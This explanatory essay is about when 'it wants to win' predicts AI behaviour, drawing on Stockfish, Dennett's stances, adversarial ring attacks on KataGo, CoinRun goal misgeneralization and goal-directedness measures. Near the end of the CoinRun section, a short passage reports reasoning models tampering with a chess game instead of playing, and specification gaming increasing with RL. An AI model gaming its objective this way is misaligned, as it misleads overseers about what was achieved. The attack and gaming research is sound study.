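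Each 400 points of rating difference multiplies the ratio of the two players' expected scores by ten, so the ratio is 10 to 1 at 400 points and 100 to 1 at 800. The formula can therefore predict games between players who have never met. If Anna is 400 points ahead of Ben and Ben is 400 ahead of Carla, Anna should score about 0.99 against Carla.

The ratings come from past results. After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and the expected score. With a factor of 20, a player rated 800 points above the opponent gains about 0.2 points for a win and loses about 19.8 for a defeat, so the gap stays at 800 if the player wins a hundred games for each defeat.

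The strongest chess programs are rated around 3,600 on lists of programs, and the best human players are rated about 2,800. We can't compare these numbers directly, because rating differences are meaningful only within a pool of players linked by games against one another or common opponents. Adding 500 points to every program's rating would not change any prediction about games between programs. A player's rating can also differ a lot between pools. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained, for example, was rated almost 600 points lower among programs than among people on Lichess.

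The figure of 0.99 for Stockfish against a world champion is therefore illustrative rather than measured. Against a club player rated 1,500, the mismatch between the rating pools hardly matters. With a gap of 2,100 points, the formula gives the club player an expected score of about 0.000006. If the true gap were only 1,500, the expected score would still be only about 0.0002, so a technical failure such as a power cut is probably a bigger threat to Stockfish than the club player's moves.

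### Unpredictable moves, predictable result

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about this asymmetry for many years, calls it Vingean uncertainty, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. When Vinge tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, the editor John Campbell told him that no one could write it. An author can't work out in detail what a much cleverer character would think of. But according to the article *Vingean uncertainty*, we can still know something about such a character. As we come to think that a program is more intelligent, we become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their outcome.

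The argument about actions appears in Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*. Anyone who always knew where Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, was going to move could play at least as well by making the same moves, so a weaker player can't predict them all. A reader correctly objected that a person could carry out Deep Blue's calculations on paper, so the principle holds only for predictors with limited time or computing power. Arbital's version limits them to what they can do without a machine. With that limit, the principle applies to Stockfish, because nobody could retrace even a search of ten million positions by hand in a lifetime.

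The principle is also consistent with a weaker player predicting many individual moves, but it fails for very simple games. People can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no program can surprise them by playing better.

A thought experiment in *Vingean uncertainty* shows how you can be unsure about every move and still be sure about the result. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to every legal move. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with the probabilities you would assign for Deep Blue in the same position. Your expectations about the next move are the same for both programs, but you expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to lose.

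Suppose that on each turn you assign a total probability of 5 percent to moves that look like blunders to you, and that this is accurate, so Deep Blue makes such a move on one turn in 20. The move is usually better than it looks, because Deep Blue chooses the move that its search scores highest, and a surprising choice suggests that the search found something you missed. RandomBlue makes such a move only by chance, so the move is probably as bad as it looks. The probability that RandomBlue gets through 40 moves without one is 0.95^40, or about 13 percent.

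A surprising move should therefore make you more confident that Deep Blue will win and less confident that RandomBlue will. Someone with unlimited computing power wouldn't need to reason this way, because they could follow every line of play to its end and would know which apparent blunders were good moves. The rest of us can know more about the result than we could work out from our guesses about individual moves.

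But something can reach a predictable end by an unpredictable path without having a goal. In *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, a discussion of one of Yudkowsky's essays, a reader pointed out that nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, though we can be confident that about half of a long series will be heads. In 10,000 tosses, the number of heads will be between 4,900 and 5,100 about 95 percent of the time.

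The coin differs from Stockfish in two ways. The prediction about the coin follows from the probabilities of the individual tosses, whereas the prediction about Deep Blue doesn't follow from your probabilities for its moves. Stockfish also corrects for interference. If its opponent spoils one plan, it changes its later moves and usually wins another way, but if someone turns 500 of the heads over to tails, later tosses won't make up for it.

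### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had used a chess computer to explain goal descriptions decades earlier. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, distinguished three ways to predict what such a computer will do, which he called stances. Here they are applied to Stockfish:

| Stance | How to predict the move | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Trace the electrical state of the circuits | We have the right physics and measurements |
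| Design | Follow the program's instructions | The computer also works as designed |
| Intentional | Work out the best move for a player who wants to win | The program is also good enough to find that move |

The physical and design stances rely on mechanistic accounts, which describe the parts and operations that produce the move. Dennett thought tracing a chess computer's physics would be possible in principle but "pointless and herculean". People use the physical stance mostly for breakdowns, such as predicting that a computer won't respond because it isn't plugged in. In the design stance, they ignore the circuits and assume that every part of the program works as designed.

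Dennett wrote in 1971 that the best chess computers were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, and that an opponent's best hope was to treat the machine like an intelligent human player. The opponent decides what the computer is aiming for, what information it has and what the rules allow, then asks which move would be most rational. The prediction may depend, for example, on whether the computer has information about the opponent's weakness for exchanging knights for bishops.

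Dennett called such predictions "very precarious". We may be wrong about the program's goals or information, there may be no single best move, or we may not be good enough at chess to find it. The program may also have a weakness that makes it play badly, which we would miss from the intentional stance because we assume good play. He recommended the stance when we have reason to think that a system is well designed for its goals and when the other two stances are impractical. We can also switch between stances without contradiction, for example by treating the computer as an opponent during a game and as a physical machine when repairing its wiring.

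### Two positions

How well the goal description predicts a move depends on the position. In the first example, White has a king on g1, a rook on e1 and pawns on a2, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a queen on b3 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. It is White's turn, and there are 23 legal moves.

White can checkmate by moving the rook to e8. The rook attacks along the whole back row, Black's own pawns block the king's other escape squares, and the queen can't capture or block the rook. No other move gives mate. So if Stockfish is playing White at full strength, we can predict its exact move without running it or knowing anything about its code. The goal description is enough here because even a beginner can find the best move.

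The second example is a standard opening position, reached after 1. d4 d5 2. c4 e6 3. Nc3 Nf6 4. Bg5 Be7 5. e3 O-O 6. Nf3 Nbd7 7. Rc1 c6. White now has 39 legal moves. If Stockfish is White, we can be confident that it won't put its bishop on h6, where a pawn would take it for nothing. But it has several sensible moves, including the other bishop to d3, the queen to c2 and a pawn to a3, and we can't predict which it will choose just from knowing that it is trying to win. We would have to solve the chess problem ourselves. Even that might not be enough, because Stockfish sometimes misses the best move, and when two moves are about equally good, the choice can depend on details of its search.

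We can still predict the result. If its opponent is a club player, Stockfish will almost certainly win from the second position too.

Dennett later gave a rough estimate that the intentional stance usually rules out only about 90 percent of the legal moves. In a typical position with 35 legal moves, that would leave three or four. Someone who guessed among them at random would have about one chance in 6 × 10^21 of correctly predicting 40 moves in a row.

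### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argued that a description like this can pick out something real even if it seldom names the right move. His test is whether it describes the data more briefly than a complete list would.

His example is a picture of five black bars, made of 900 black and white dots, with some of the dots changed at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If 1 percent of the dots are wrong, we can describe the bars in a few words and then list the nine exceptions. Identifying one dot out of 900 takes about ten bits, so the exceptions take about 90. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing the exceptions this way would take more than 2,000 bits, and even the most efficient code would need about 730 on average. At 50 percent, no code does better than the full list, and the bars are no longer there in any useful sense.

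We can apply the same test to Stockfish's moves. Identifying one of 35 legal moves takes about 5.1 bits. The goal description narrows these to three or four, and identifying one of those takes about 1.8 bits. For 40 moves, that is about 72 bits instead of 205, as long as Stockfish's move is always among those left. Each exception takes extra bits to record. By this test, "it wants to win" describes a real pattern in Stockfish's play, even though the description seldom identifies the exact move.

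Dennett also allowed that two people can describe the same data differently and both be right. In his example, Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated pattern with an error rate of 5 percent. Both bet on the next dot and make money. Brown is right more often, but Jones can work out each prediction faster and place more bets. Which pattern is better depends on how much the errors cost and how much computation is available.

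Dennett's test measures how short a description is, but not how easy it is to use. The centre column of Rule 30 can be described very briefly by giving the rule, the starting cell and the number of steps, but nobody knows how to get a distant cell from that description without running the rule. Dennett made the same observation about programs that generate random-looking numbers. The shortest exact description of a game by Stockfish may likewise be its program, its settings and the opponent's moves. That description contains every move, but we would have to repeat the whole search to read them, whereas we can use "it wants to win" immediately.

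Dennett's most extreme example is a chess computer built inside the Game of Life, which is possible because Life can run any program. Such a pattern might contain trillions of cells, and one move might take hundreds of thousands of generations, so predicting the move cell by cell would take roughly 10^18 updates. If we know which groups of gliders stand for which chess moves, we can instead look at the position and ask what a good player would do.

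This assumes that somebody has already worked out the code that connects gliders with moves, which might be very hard to do from the cells alone. The shorter method is also less reliable. Applying the rule to every cell always gives the right answer, but a prediction based on chess can fail if the program plays badly or if stray debris destroys the pattern during the game. The goal is a coarse description that is right most of the time, unlike Rule 128, which predicts the black blocks of Rule 146 without error.

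### When the goal description is valid

We can rely on a goal description only under certain conditions. First, our question has to be about the outcome the system aims for. We can use "it wants to win" to predict who will probably win, but not whether the game will last 30 moves or 60, or on which square the losing king will end up.

Things that help with almost any way of winning are a partial exception. We can predict that Stockfish will usually be ahead in material before it gives checkmate, although material isn't its final aim. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of an alien machine with superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the aliens wanted the electricity for.

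The system also has to be competent in the situation we are asking about. Two copies of Stockfish have the same goal, but they can't both win, and their game will often be a draw. If Stockfish starts without its queen against a strong grandmaster, or runs at one of its reduced skill levels, we can no longer predict from its goal alone that it will win.

Kasparov's matches against Deep Blue show how much competence matters. He won the first match in 1996 with three wins and one loss. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quotes him explaining that he tried not to give the computer anything concrete to calculate towards, because without a target it "drifts planlessly and gets into trouble". He lost to an improved version a year later. "It wants to win" was equally true of both versions.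 Kasparov had to think about how the machine worked to find its weakness in 1996.

Thinking about the mechanism had also misled Kasparov. In the first game in 1996, Deep Blue gave up a pawn for a long-term advantage, and he was stunned because he believed a computer would never make such a move. Deep Blue had no human feeling for pawn structure, but its search found the move. A vague mechanistic account, such as "it's only a machine", can lead to worse predictions than a description of the system's goal.

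We also can't learn the limits of a system's competence from its goal. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. A human player who wanted to win badly enough might do that, or distract the opponent. We know that Stockfish won't because its mechanism only allows it to return a move.

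The outcome also has to hold when circumstances change. Imagine a program that knows only the moves 1. e4, 2. Bc4, 3. Qh5 and 4. Qxf7, the trap called scholar's mate. Against someone who falls for it every time, the program wins every game, and we might say that it wants to win. But if Black answers the third move with a pawn to g6, the pawn blocks the queen's path to f7, and the program can't play its fourth move. A few games against other opponents would show that it wins only when they fall for the trap.

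Stockfish passes this test. It keeps winning against people who choose a different opening, defend better or deliberately play strange moves. Another supplement to the book, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, describes this as steering the game towards checkmate whatever the human does. To test a new program in the same way, we could write down our prediction, then vary the opponents and starting positions and count how often it wins.

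Finally, the goal description has to predict new cases better than simpler descriptions do. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom from wherever we release it. Both "it wants to be at the bottom" and "it rolls downhill" predict this, but the second also predicts more about the path. Their predictions differ if we put a ridge between the marble and the lowest point. A system that wanted to reach the bottom, and was good at it, would find a way over or around the ridge, whereas a slow marble gets stuck behind it.

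For Stockfish, a simpler alternative to "it wants to win" is "it takes the most valuable piece it can". In the position with the mate on e8, this rule predicts that White's a-pawn will take the black queen. The goal description predicts the rook move, which is what Stockfish would play.

Stockfish's record of past results is a stronger alternative to the goal description. Elo ratings are better for predicting who will win an ordinary game, because we can use them to calculate how likely a result is, without mentioning what Stockfish wants. The goal description is useful in cases that the record doesn't cover. For example, it lets us predict that Stockfish will turn down a free queen if taking it would let the opponent escape with a draw, and that in a lost position it will accept a draw if it can find one, since a draw is better than a loss. We can't predict either choice from a rating.

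### Does Stockfish really want to win?

None of these tests requires Stockfish to have feelings. Dennett wrote in 1971 that a system meets his definition if we can predict it by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, whether or not it really has them. We could call what we ascribe "Intentional whatnots" and still make the same predictions.

By 1991 Dennett was defending what he called mild realism, the view that beliefs and desires are real patterns in behaviour. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs would be real only if there were matching structures in the brain. Paul Churchland, at the other extreme, held that there are no beliefs. Dennett replied to Fodor that a pattern can arise without being explicitly represented inside the system, just as a bird's wing follows the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them.

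Stockfish's code gives checkmate an extreme score and searches for moves with high scores, so something inside it corresponds to the aim of winning. A neural network has replaced its old formulas for king safety, but a commentator can still predict moves by assuming that Stockfish wants to keep its king safe. Researchers would have to study the network itself, not just watch games, to find out whether anything inside it corresponds to that aim.

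Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" in this behavioural sense. They compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and an electric motor have very little in common inside, but we call both engines because of what they do. Similarly, they call a system intelligent if it predicts and steers. They say we can be sure that Deep Blue had no passion for chess, because people fully understood its code, but it still behaved as though it wanted to win.

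They add that a system's skill doesn't determine what it aims for. Two systems that are very good at predicting the same thing will make similar predictions, but two that are very good at steering may steer towards opposite ends. If someone reversed the scores in Stockfish, it would use the same search to try to get its own king checkmated, and we would have to reverse our prediction of the result. So we need separate evidence about what a system is aiming for.

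They support this picture with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In their summary, anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if it had probabilistic beliefs and a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. But the theorem alone doesn't make goal descriptions informative. We could describe any program as having a utility function that values exactly the moves it makes. That description would fit every game but predict nothing until we had seen the moves. "It wants to win" is a better description because it is short and could turn out to be false.

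The computer scientist Lance Fortnow rejects this way of talking. In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response to the book, he argues that a computer only follows its instructions. We often can't tell from a program's code what it will do, as Rice's theorem shows for programs in general. But Fortnow warns against treating our failure to understand an algorithm as evidence that it has desires. If an AI system seems to pursue goals, he writes, that is a result of its training, and treating the system as an agent "substitutes metaphor for mechanism".

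Fortnow is right that complexity isn't evidence of a goal. Rule 30 is hard to predict, but nobody has found a goal that helps to predict it. The evidence that Stockfish aims to win is that it reaches the same result in thousands of varied games. This goal description is compatible with saying that the behaviour comes from training, because training explains how the system came to behave that way, while the goal description lets us predict what it will do next.

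Readers raised similar points in the comments. One asked why following instructions at a low level couldn't amount to agency at a higher level. Another asked whether Fortnow thinks human brains do something other than computation, because if they don't, computation can evidently produce things that at least appear to have desires. This is a good reply to the claim that nothing that follows instructions can want anything, but it doesn't show that any particular program wants anything.

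A third reader suggested that Dennett's intentional stance might suit language models better than the design stance, and added that Rice's theorem makes the physical stance more or less infeasible. The theorem doesn't stop us from tracing one run of a program for as many steps as we like, and tracing Stockfish is hard only because of the amount of work involved.

Fortnow makes his best point when he argues that Yudkowsky and Soares first say we can reason about AI as though it had desires, then treat a superintelligent AI as something that acts in its own interest. The second claim needs its own evidence, as Stockfish shows. Stockfish steers very effectively towards checkmate, but it does nothing to stop anyone from switching it off in the middle of a game it is winning. A player who wants to win would resist, but predicting the same of Stockfish applies the description "it wants to win"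 to a situation where Stockfish has no competence and no means of acting.

Yudkowsky and Soares also warn against attributing human motives to machines. They reject the argument that AI systems will take revenge for being made to work without pay, because a system can be intelligent without feeling anything like human resentment. Both sides therefore agree that steering towards a goal doesn't require human emotions, but they disagree about whether a much more capable system would pursue its goals in as many situations as a person does. Chess programs can't settle this, because they only choose moves on a board.

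### Wolfram's argument about AI

In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, Wolfram (2023) argues that if an AI system makes full use of computation, its behaviour will be irreducible and we won't be able to foresee what it will do. Looking inside won't give us a simple explanation of what it did, because we would have to trace all the steps. He also argues that no set of rules can guarantee that it will never do anything bad, so there will always be a "possibility of surprise".

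We can predict with great confidence that Stockfish will beat a club player, although nobody knows a way to get its exact moves with substantially less computation. So the argument goes too far if it means that we can't know what such a system will bring about. Wolfram allows for this when he writes that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", features that we can predict even though we can't predict the whole system. The winner of Stockfish's game against a club player is such a feature, but its move in a quiet position apparently isn't. The disagreement is then about whether the features that matter to us are predictable, and we can't tell that from irreducibility alone.

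Wolfram also doubts that the AI systems of 2023 were irreducible in practice. He notes that data passes through the layers of a typical neural network only once, which makes the computation too shallow to be irreducible. ChatGPT feeds its own text back in, so he suspects it could in principle carry out any computation, but he thinks it was almost always doing shallow ones.

His claim about guarantees is stronger than his claim about prediction. An expected score of 0.99 is a good reason to bet on Stockfish, but it doesn't guarantee a win in the next game. Some guarantees are possible, however complicated the computation is. If a program checks each move against the rules of chess before playing it, and the check is correct, it will never play an illegal move, whatever happened in its search. This works because the program can tell from the position, in a fraction of a second, whether a move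 is legal. Whether an action will turn out to be bad depends on what happens afterwards, and nobody has a comparably simple check for that.

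## Game-playing programs for which the goal description failed

Even a program that wins almost every game can fail to do what its goal description predicts. The chess program Stockfish can be far ahead in a blocked position and never win it. KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, lost more than 97 percent of its games against an opponent that loses to human amateurs. An agent in a simple video game appeared to be pursuing a coin until researchers moved the coin. Each failure violates a different condition for relying on a goal description.

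### Stockfish and fortresses

A fortress is a defensive position that the stronger side can't break into, however many extra pieces it has. The forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows one in which White has extra rooks but nothing useful to do with them. Black can move the king back and forth for the rest of the game. People can easily see that this is a draw, but Stockfish gives White a winning score until its search reaches the draw under the 50-move rule.

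Moving a rook around leaves White's extra material on the board, so Stockfish's score at the end of its search can stay high along every line until the search reaches the draw under the fifty-move rule. That draw is 100 plies away just after a capture or a pawn move, but only 20 plies away once each side has made 40 moves without either.

Fortresses also occur in games between strong programs. In a computer tournament, Leela Chess Zero built one from a lost position against Stockfish and drew. According to *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, by Monroe and Chalmers, Stockfish scored the position at +7 after searching 11 billion positions. The score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves, although +3 normally means a more than 99 percent chance of winning.

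Predicting Stockfish's play from its goal requires that it be competent in the position we are asking about, and here it isn't. It is still searching for a win and is much stronger than any human overall, but we can't infer that it will win this position. We would also be wrong to expect it to keep its opponent from building a fortress, because it doesn't detect the danger.

Some fortresses are easier for Stockfish. *Diversifying AI* (2023), a paper on creative chess, includes a drawn position in which Black has two bishops and a knight against a king and pawns, but locked pawns trap all three pieces in a corner. According to the paper, Stockfish seems to have less trouble with this position than with a similar one that requires pattern recognition, probably because there are fewer lines to calculate.

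The forum post gives no test results for its claim that Leela handles fortresses no better than Stockfish. The tournament game is stronger evidence that at least one of Leela's networks does handle them better, though it is only one game.

Stockfish's code is public, so people could explain how this weakness arises. That explanation doesn't identify every fortress that Stockfish will misjudge, and finding them still requires running the network. The developers have mostly left the problem alone. According to a comment on the post, every change to Stockfish has to pass a series of test games, and fortresses are too rare for detecting them to have been worth the extra code. The commenter thinks it wouldn't be very difficult to make a version that fixed the problem but was slightly weaker overall.

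### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a tree search, and its developers measure the amount of search in visits. With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions, and learned only from its own moves. It could not see the numbers inside KataGo's network, but it could run the network on any position to see what KataGo was likely to play.

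The first attacker got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. A simple rule against early passing stopped this, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the version with the rule. The researchers then trained a new attacker against that version.

The new attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search lowered the attacker's win rate, but it still won 72 percent of 50 games at 10 million visits, where a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

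Yet the attacker loses to amateurs. By the Elo formula, an expected score of 0.973 against KataGo means a lead of about 620 points, which should leave no human a realistic chance against the attacker. The formula assumes that a player who beats a strong opponent will also beat the weaker players that opponent beats. That assumption fails here because the attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but still loses to amateurs.

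People can also learn the method. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 percent of games on an online server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks against several other strong Go programs.

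KataGo fails the condition that the outcome has to hold when circumstances change. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses. But those people were presumably trying to play good Go. To find the failure, someone had to search for any way of beating KataGo, including ways that would be useless against anyone else. The description "it wants to win" still predicts the results of KataGo's games against ordinary players very well, but it predicts poorly when the opponent knows the ring attack.

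### Defences that held only in part

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original attacker rarely won. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it began winning again with a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked newer versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. In one, an attacker and a copy of KataGo took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly, whereas KataGo's convolutional network combines information mainly from neighbouring points.

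| Program attacked | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
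| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The first four results come from Wang and colleagues. The rest come from Tseng and colleagues, who give the 27 percent figure in *Beyond the Board*, a summary of their work. The attackers had different amounts of training, so the table doesn't show that KataGo became more vulnerable between 2023 and 2024. The defences did make attacks harder. For example, one new attacker playing the version trained for nine rounds won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096.

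No published test appears to cover a KataGo network newer than the one from May 2024. According to KataGo's release notes from May 2026, training is continuing, so we don't know how vulnerable the current network is.

Nobody had a mechanistic account that could have predicted the ring attack, and the explanation is still incomplete. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal numbers for pairs of positions in which a single stone determined whether a ring was closed or broken. A few groups of numbers in layer 26 differed sharply, while earlier layers did not show this pattern. This suggests where the problem is, but it doesn't explain what the network is doing wrong.

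KataGo's developer suggested that the convolutional network uses a local method to judge whether a group is safe, and that this method fails for large groups. For example, a method that passes a count of empty points from stone to stone could go round a ring and count the same points twice. Someone who had known this about KataGo could have invented the ring attack by reasoning. But the vision transformer has the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolution isn't the cause. They suspect the training method, in which the program plays only against itself and may never learn to judge rings properly.

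### CoinRun: two goals that fit the same behaviour

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied a failure in which the program still played skillfully. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The training method, reinforcement learning, adjusts a neural network so that it chooses actions that earn more reward. Only the coin earned a reward, and in the training levels it was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably, so that seemed to be its goal.

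The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization because the agent's abilities carried over to the new levels but the intended goal did not.

"It wants the coin" and "it goes right" predict the same behaviour on every training level, so watching the agent on those levels, whether one or 100,000, doesn't change the odds between the two descriptions. A goal description must predict new cases better than its rivals. The coin description didn't, and nobody could have discovered this from the training levels.

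A third possibility was that the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

The researchers also examined the critic, a second network that estimates during training how much reward is still to come. They showed it images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level, but the coin made no discernible difference. Anyone who had checked this before moving the coin would have had good reason to doubt that the coin was the agent's goal.

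But the critic's estimate was highest just in front of the end wall, which would suggest that the agent would stop there, and it ran through instead. So a description of the critic alone could have led to another wrong prediction, and nobody had a full description of the network that chose the moves. The coin was always in the same place during training, and that much simpler fact would have given enough warning.

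The agent picked up the coin slightly more often than Langosco and colleagues expected of an agent that couldn't see it. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment, suggests that a small excess like this may reflect the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck, rather than a weak tendency to seek the coin.

More varied training levels largely solve the problem. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

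It is hard to guess in advance which descriptions of a program's goal need to be told apart. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When the researchers replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Both "it seeks the yellow object" and "it seeks the line" had fitted its training.

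For some systems, a broad goal such as winning predicts behavior better than a narrower one such as playing chess. In 2025, researchers told reasoning models (language models trained to work through a problem before answering) to beat a chess engine, and some tampered with the game instead of outplaying the engine.

This is an example of specification gaming, in which a system meets the stated objective in a way its designers didn't intend. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found specification gaming in models from all the leading AI companies, and found that using reinforcement learning to train models to reason increased it substantially.

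### Comparing agents with devices

One new level showed that the CoinRun agent's goal wasn't to get the coin. But a program's behavior can also be explained by a mechanism instead of a goal, such as "it turns when there is a wall in front of it". *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposed a way to compare the two kinds of explanation, based on Dennett's stances. A device follows a rule that turns its inputs into actions. An agent has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it.

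To compare them, we calculate how probable the observed behaviour would be under each kind of description. If we consider agents and devices equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

Here G is the average probability of the behaviour over all the goals we are considering, and D is its average probability over all the devices.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each of the four possible goals was to reach a different balloon. A device's next move depended only on the last move and the contents of the square in front. With four possible last moves and six kinds of square, there are 24 situations. A fixed rule assigns one of four moves to each situation, so there are 4^24, or about 2.8 × 10^14, different fixed rules.

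The probabilities are tiny, so the table gives their negative natural logarithms. Smaller numbers mean a better prediction.

| What the triangle did | As a device (−ln D) | As an agent (−ln G) |
|---|---|---|
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Went in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

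For the straight route, G is e^(−11.31), or about 1.2 × 10^−5, and D is about 1.3 × 10^−8, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is about 99.9 percent. The circles are more than 250 million times as probable under the device description as under the goal description. A triangle that took nearly twice as many steps as necessary was still classified as an agent, because reaching that balloon at all is difficult and a simple reaction rule doesn't predict it well.

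The probability that a system is an agent depends on which goals and devices we include. If we added going round in circles to the goals, the circling triangle could look like an agent too. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective.

Langosco and colleagues used the test to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. On a small grid, the test gave a 99.99 percent probability of being an agent to a program that went to where its target had been during training, and about 7 percent to one that got stuck when its starting place changed. They note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

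### Measuring how much a goal helps

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal description with random guessing. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement in our predictions when we assume that a system pursues a certain goal. Since systems can pursue a goal well or badly, the assumption includes an adjustable level of competence, β. For a single decision, the predicted probability of action a in situation s is

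p(a | s) = exp(β × U(a, s)) / Σ exp(β × U(b, s))

where U(a, s) is how good the expected result of the action is according to the goal, and the sum runs over all the possible actions b. If β is 0, every action is equally likely. The larger β is, the more strongly we expect the best action. The measure is then

MEG = the maximum over β of the average of [ln p(a | s) − ln(1/k)]

where k is the number of possible actions and the average covers what the system actually does. If it makes several decisions, we add up the terms for all of them, and U also has to take later results into account.

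Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a row of squares, and cheese is equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. Getting the cheese counts as +1 and missing it as −1.

1. The best prediction gives the move towards the cheese a probability of 0.8, which requires β = ln 2.
2. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50.
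3. For random guessing, it is ln 0.5, or about −0.69.
4. The difference is 0.19, so that is the mouse's MEG for the goal of getting the cheese.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. Its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese, so we can't tell from the score alone whether the mouse is seeking or avoiding the cheese.

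We can use the same mouse to reproduce the CoinRun problem. If the cheese is always on the right and the mouse always goes right, "it wants the cheese" and "it wants to be on the right" both score 0.69. If we place the cheese at random and the mouse still goes right every time, it gets the cheese only half the time. The score for the cheese drops to 0, while the score for being on the right stays at 0.69. The measure can separate the two goals only in a situation where they differ.

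MacDermott and colleagues also tested their measure on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent has to reach the top right corner without falling off a cliff. Wind sometimes pushes the agent towards the edge. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score on the measure fell towards zero. The score of an agent that played perfectly also fell when they enlarged the target area, because many other ways of moving would then also reach the target.

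When the researchers let a program search for the goal that best predicted the perfect agent's behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the enlarged target, so a narrower goal predicted its moves better than the one the researchers had set.

To use the measure, researchers have to be able to try out different behaviours in the environment, and the calculation may be impractical in large environments. They also have to choose which outcomes the goal can be about. If a system pursues something they didn't include, its score may be misleadingly low. If they include the system's own actions, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues think measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would be of little use.

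A high score also shows only that the goal predicts better than random guessing. The marble in the bowl could score well for "it wants to be at the bottom". Orseau and colleagues' test is stricter in this respect, because it compares goals with simple mechanisms.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that understanding a network's internal workings might eventually reveal its goals more reliably than its behaviour does. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems in their behaviour-based definition, and argues that looking for goals inside a network is also difficult because researchers have to search for unspecified objectives. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and proposes studying how goal-directed behaviour arises in simulations of many interacting agents.

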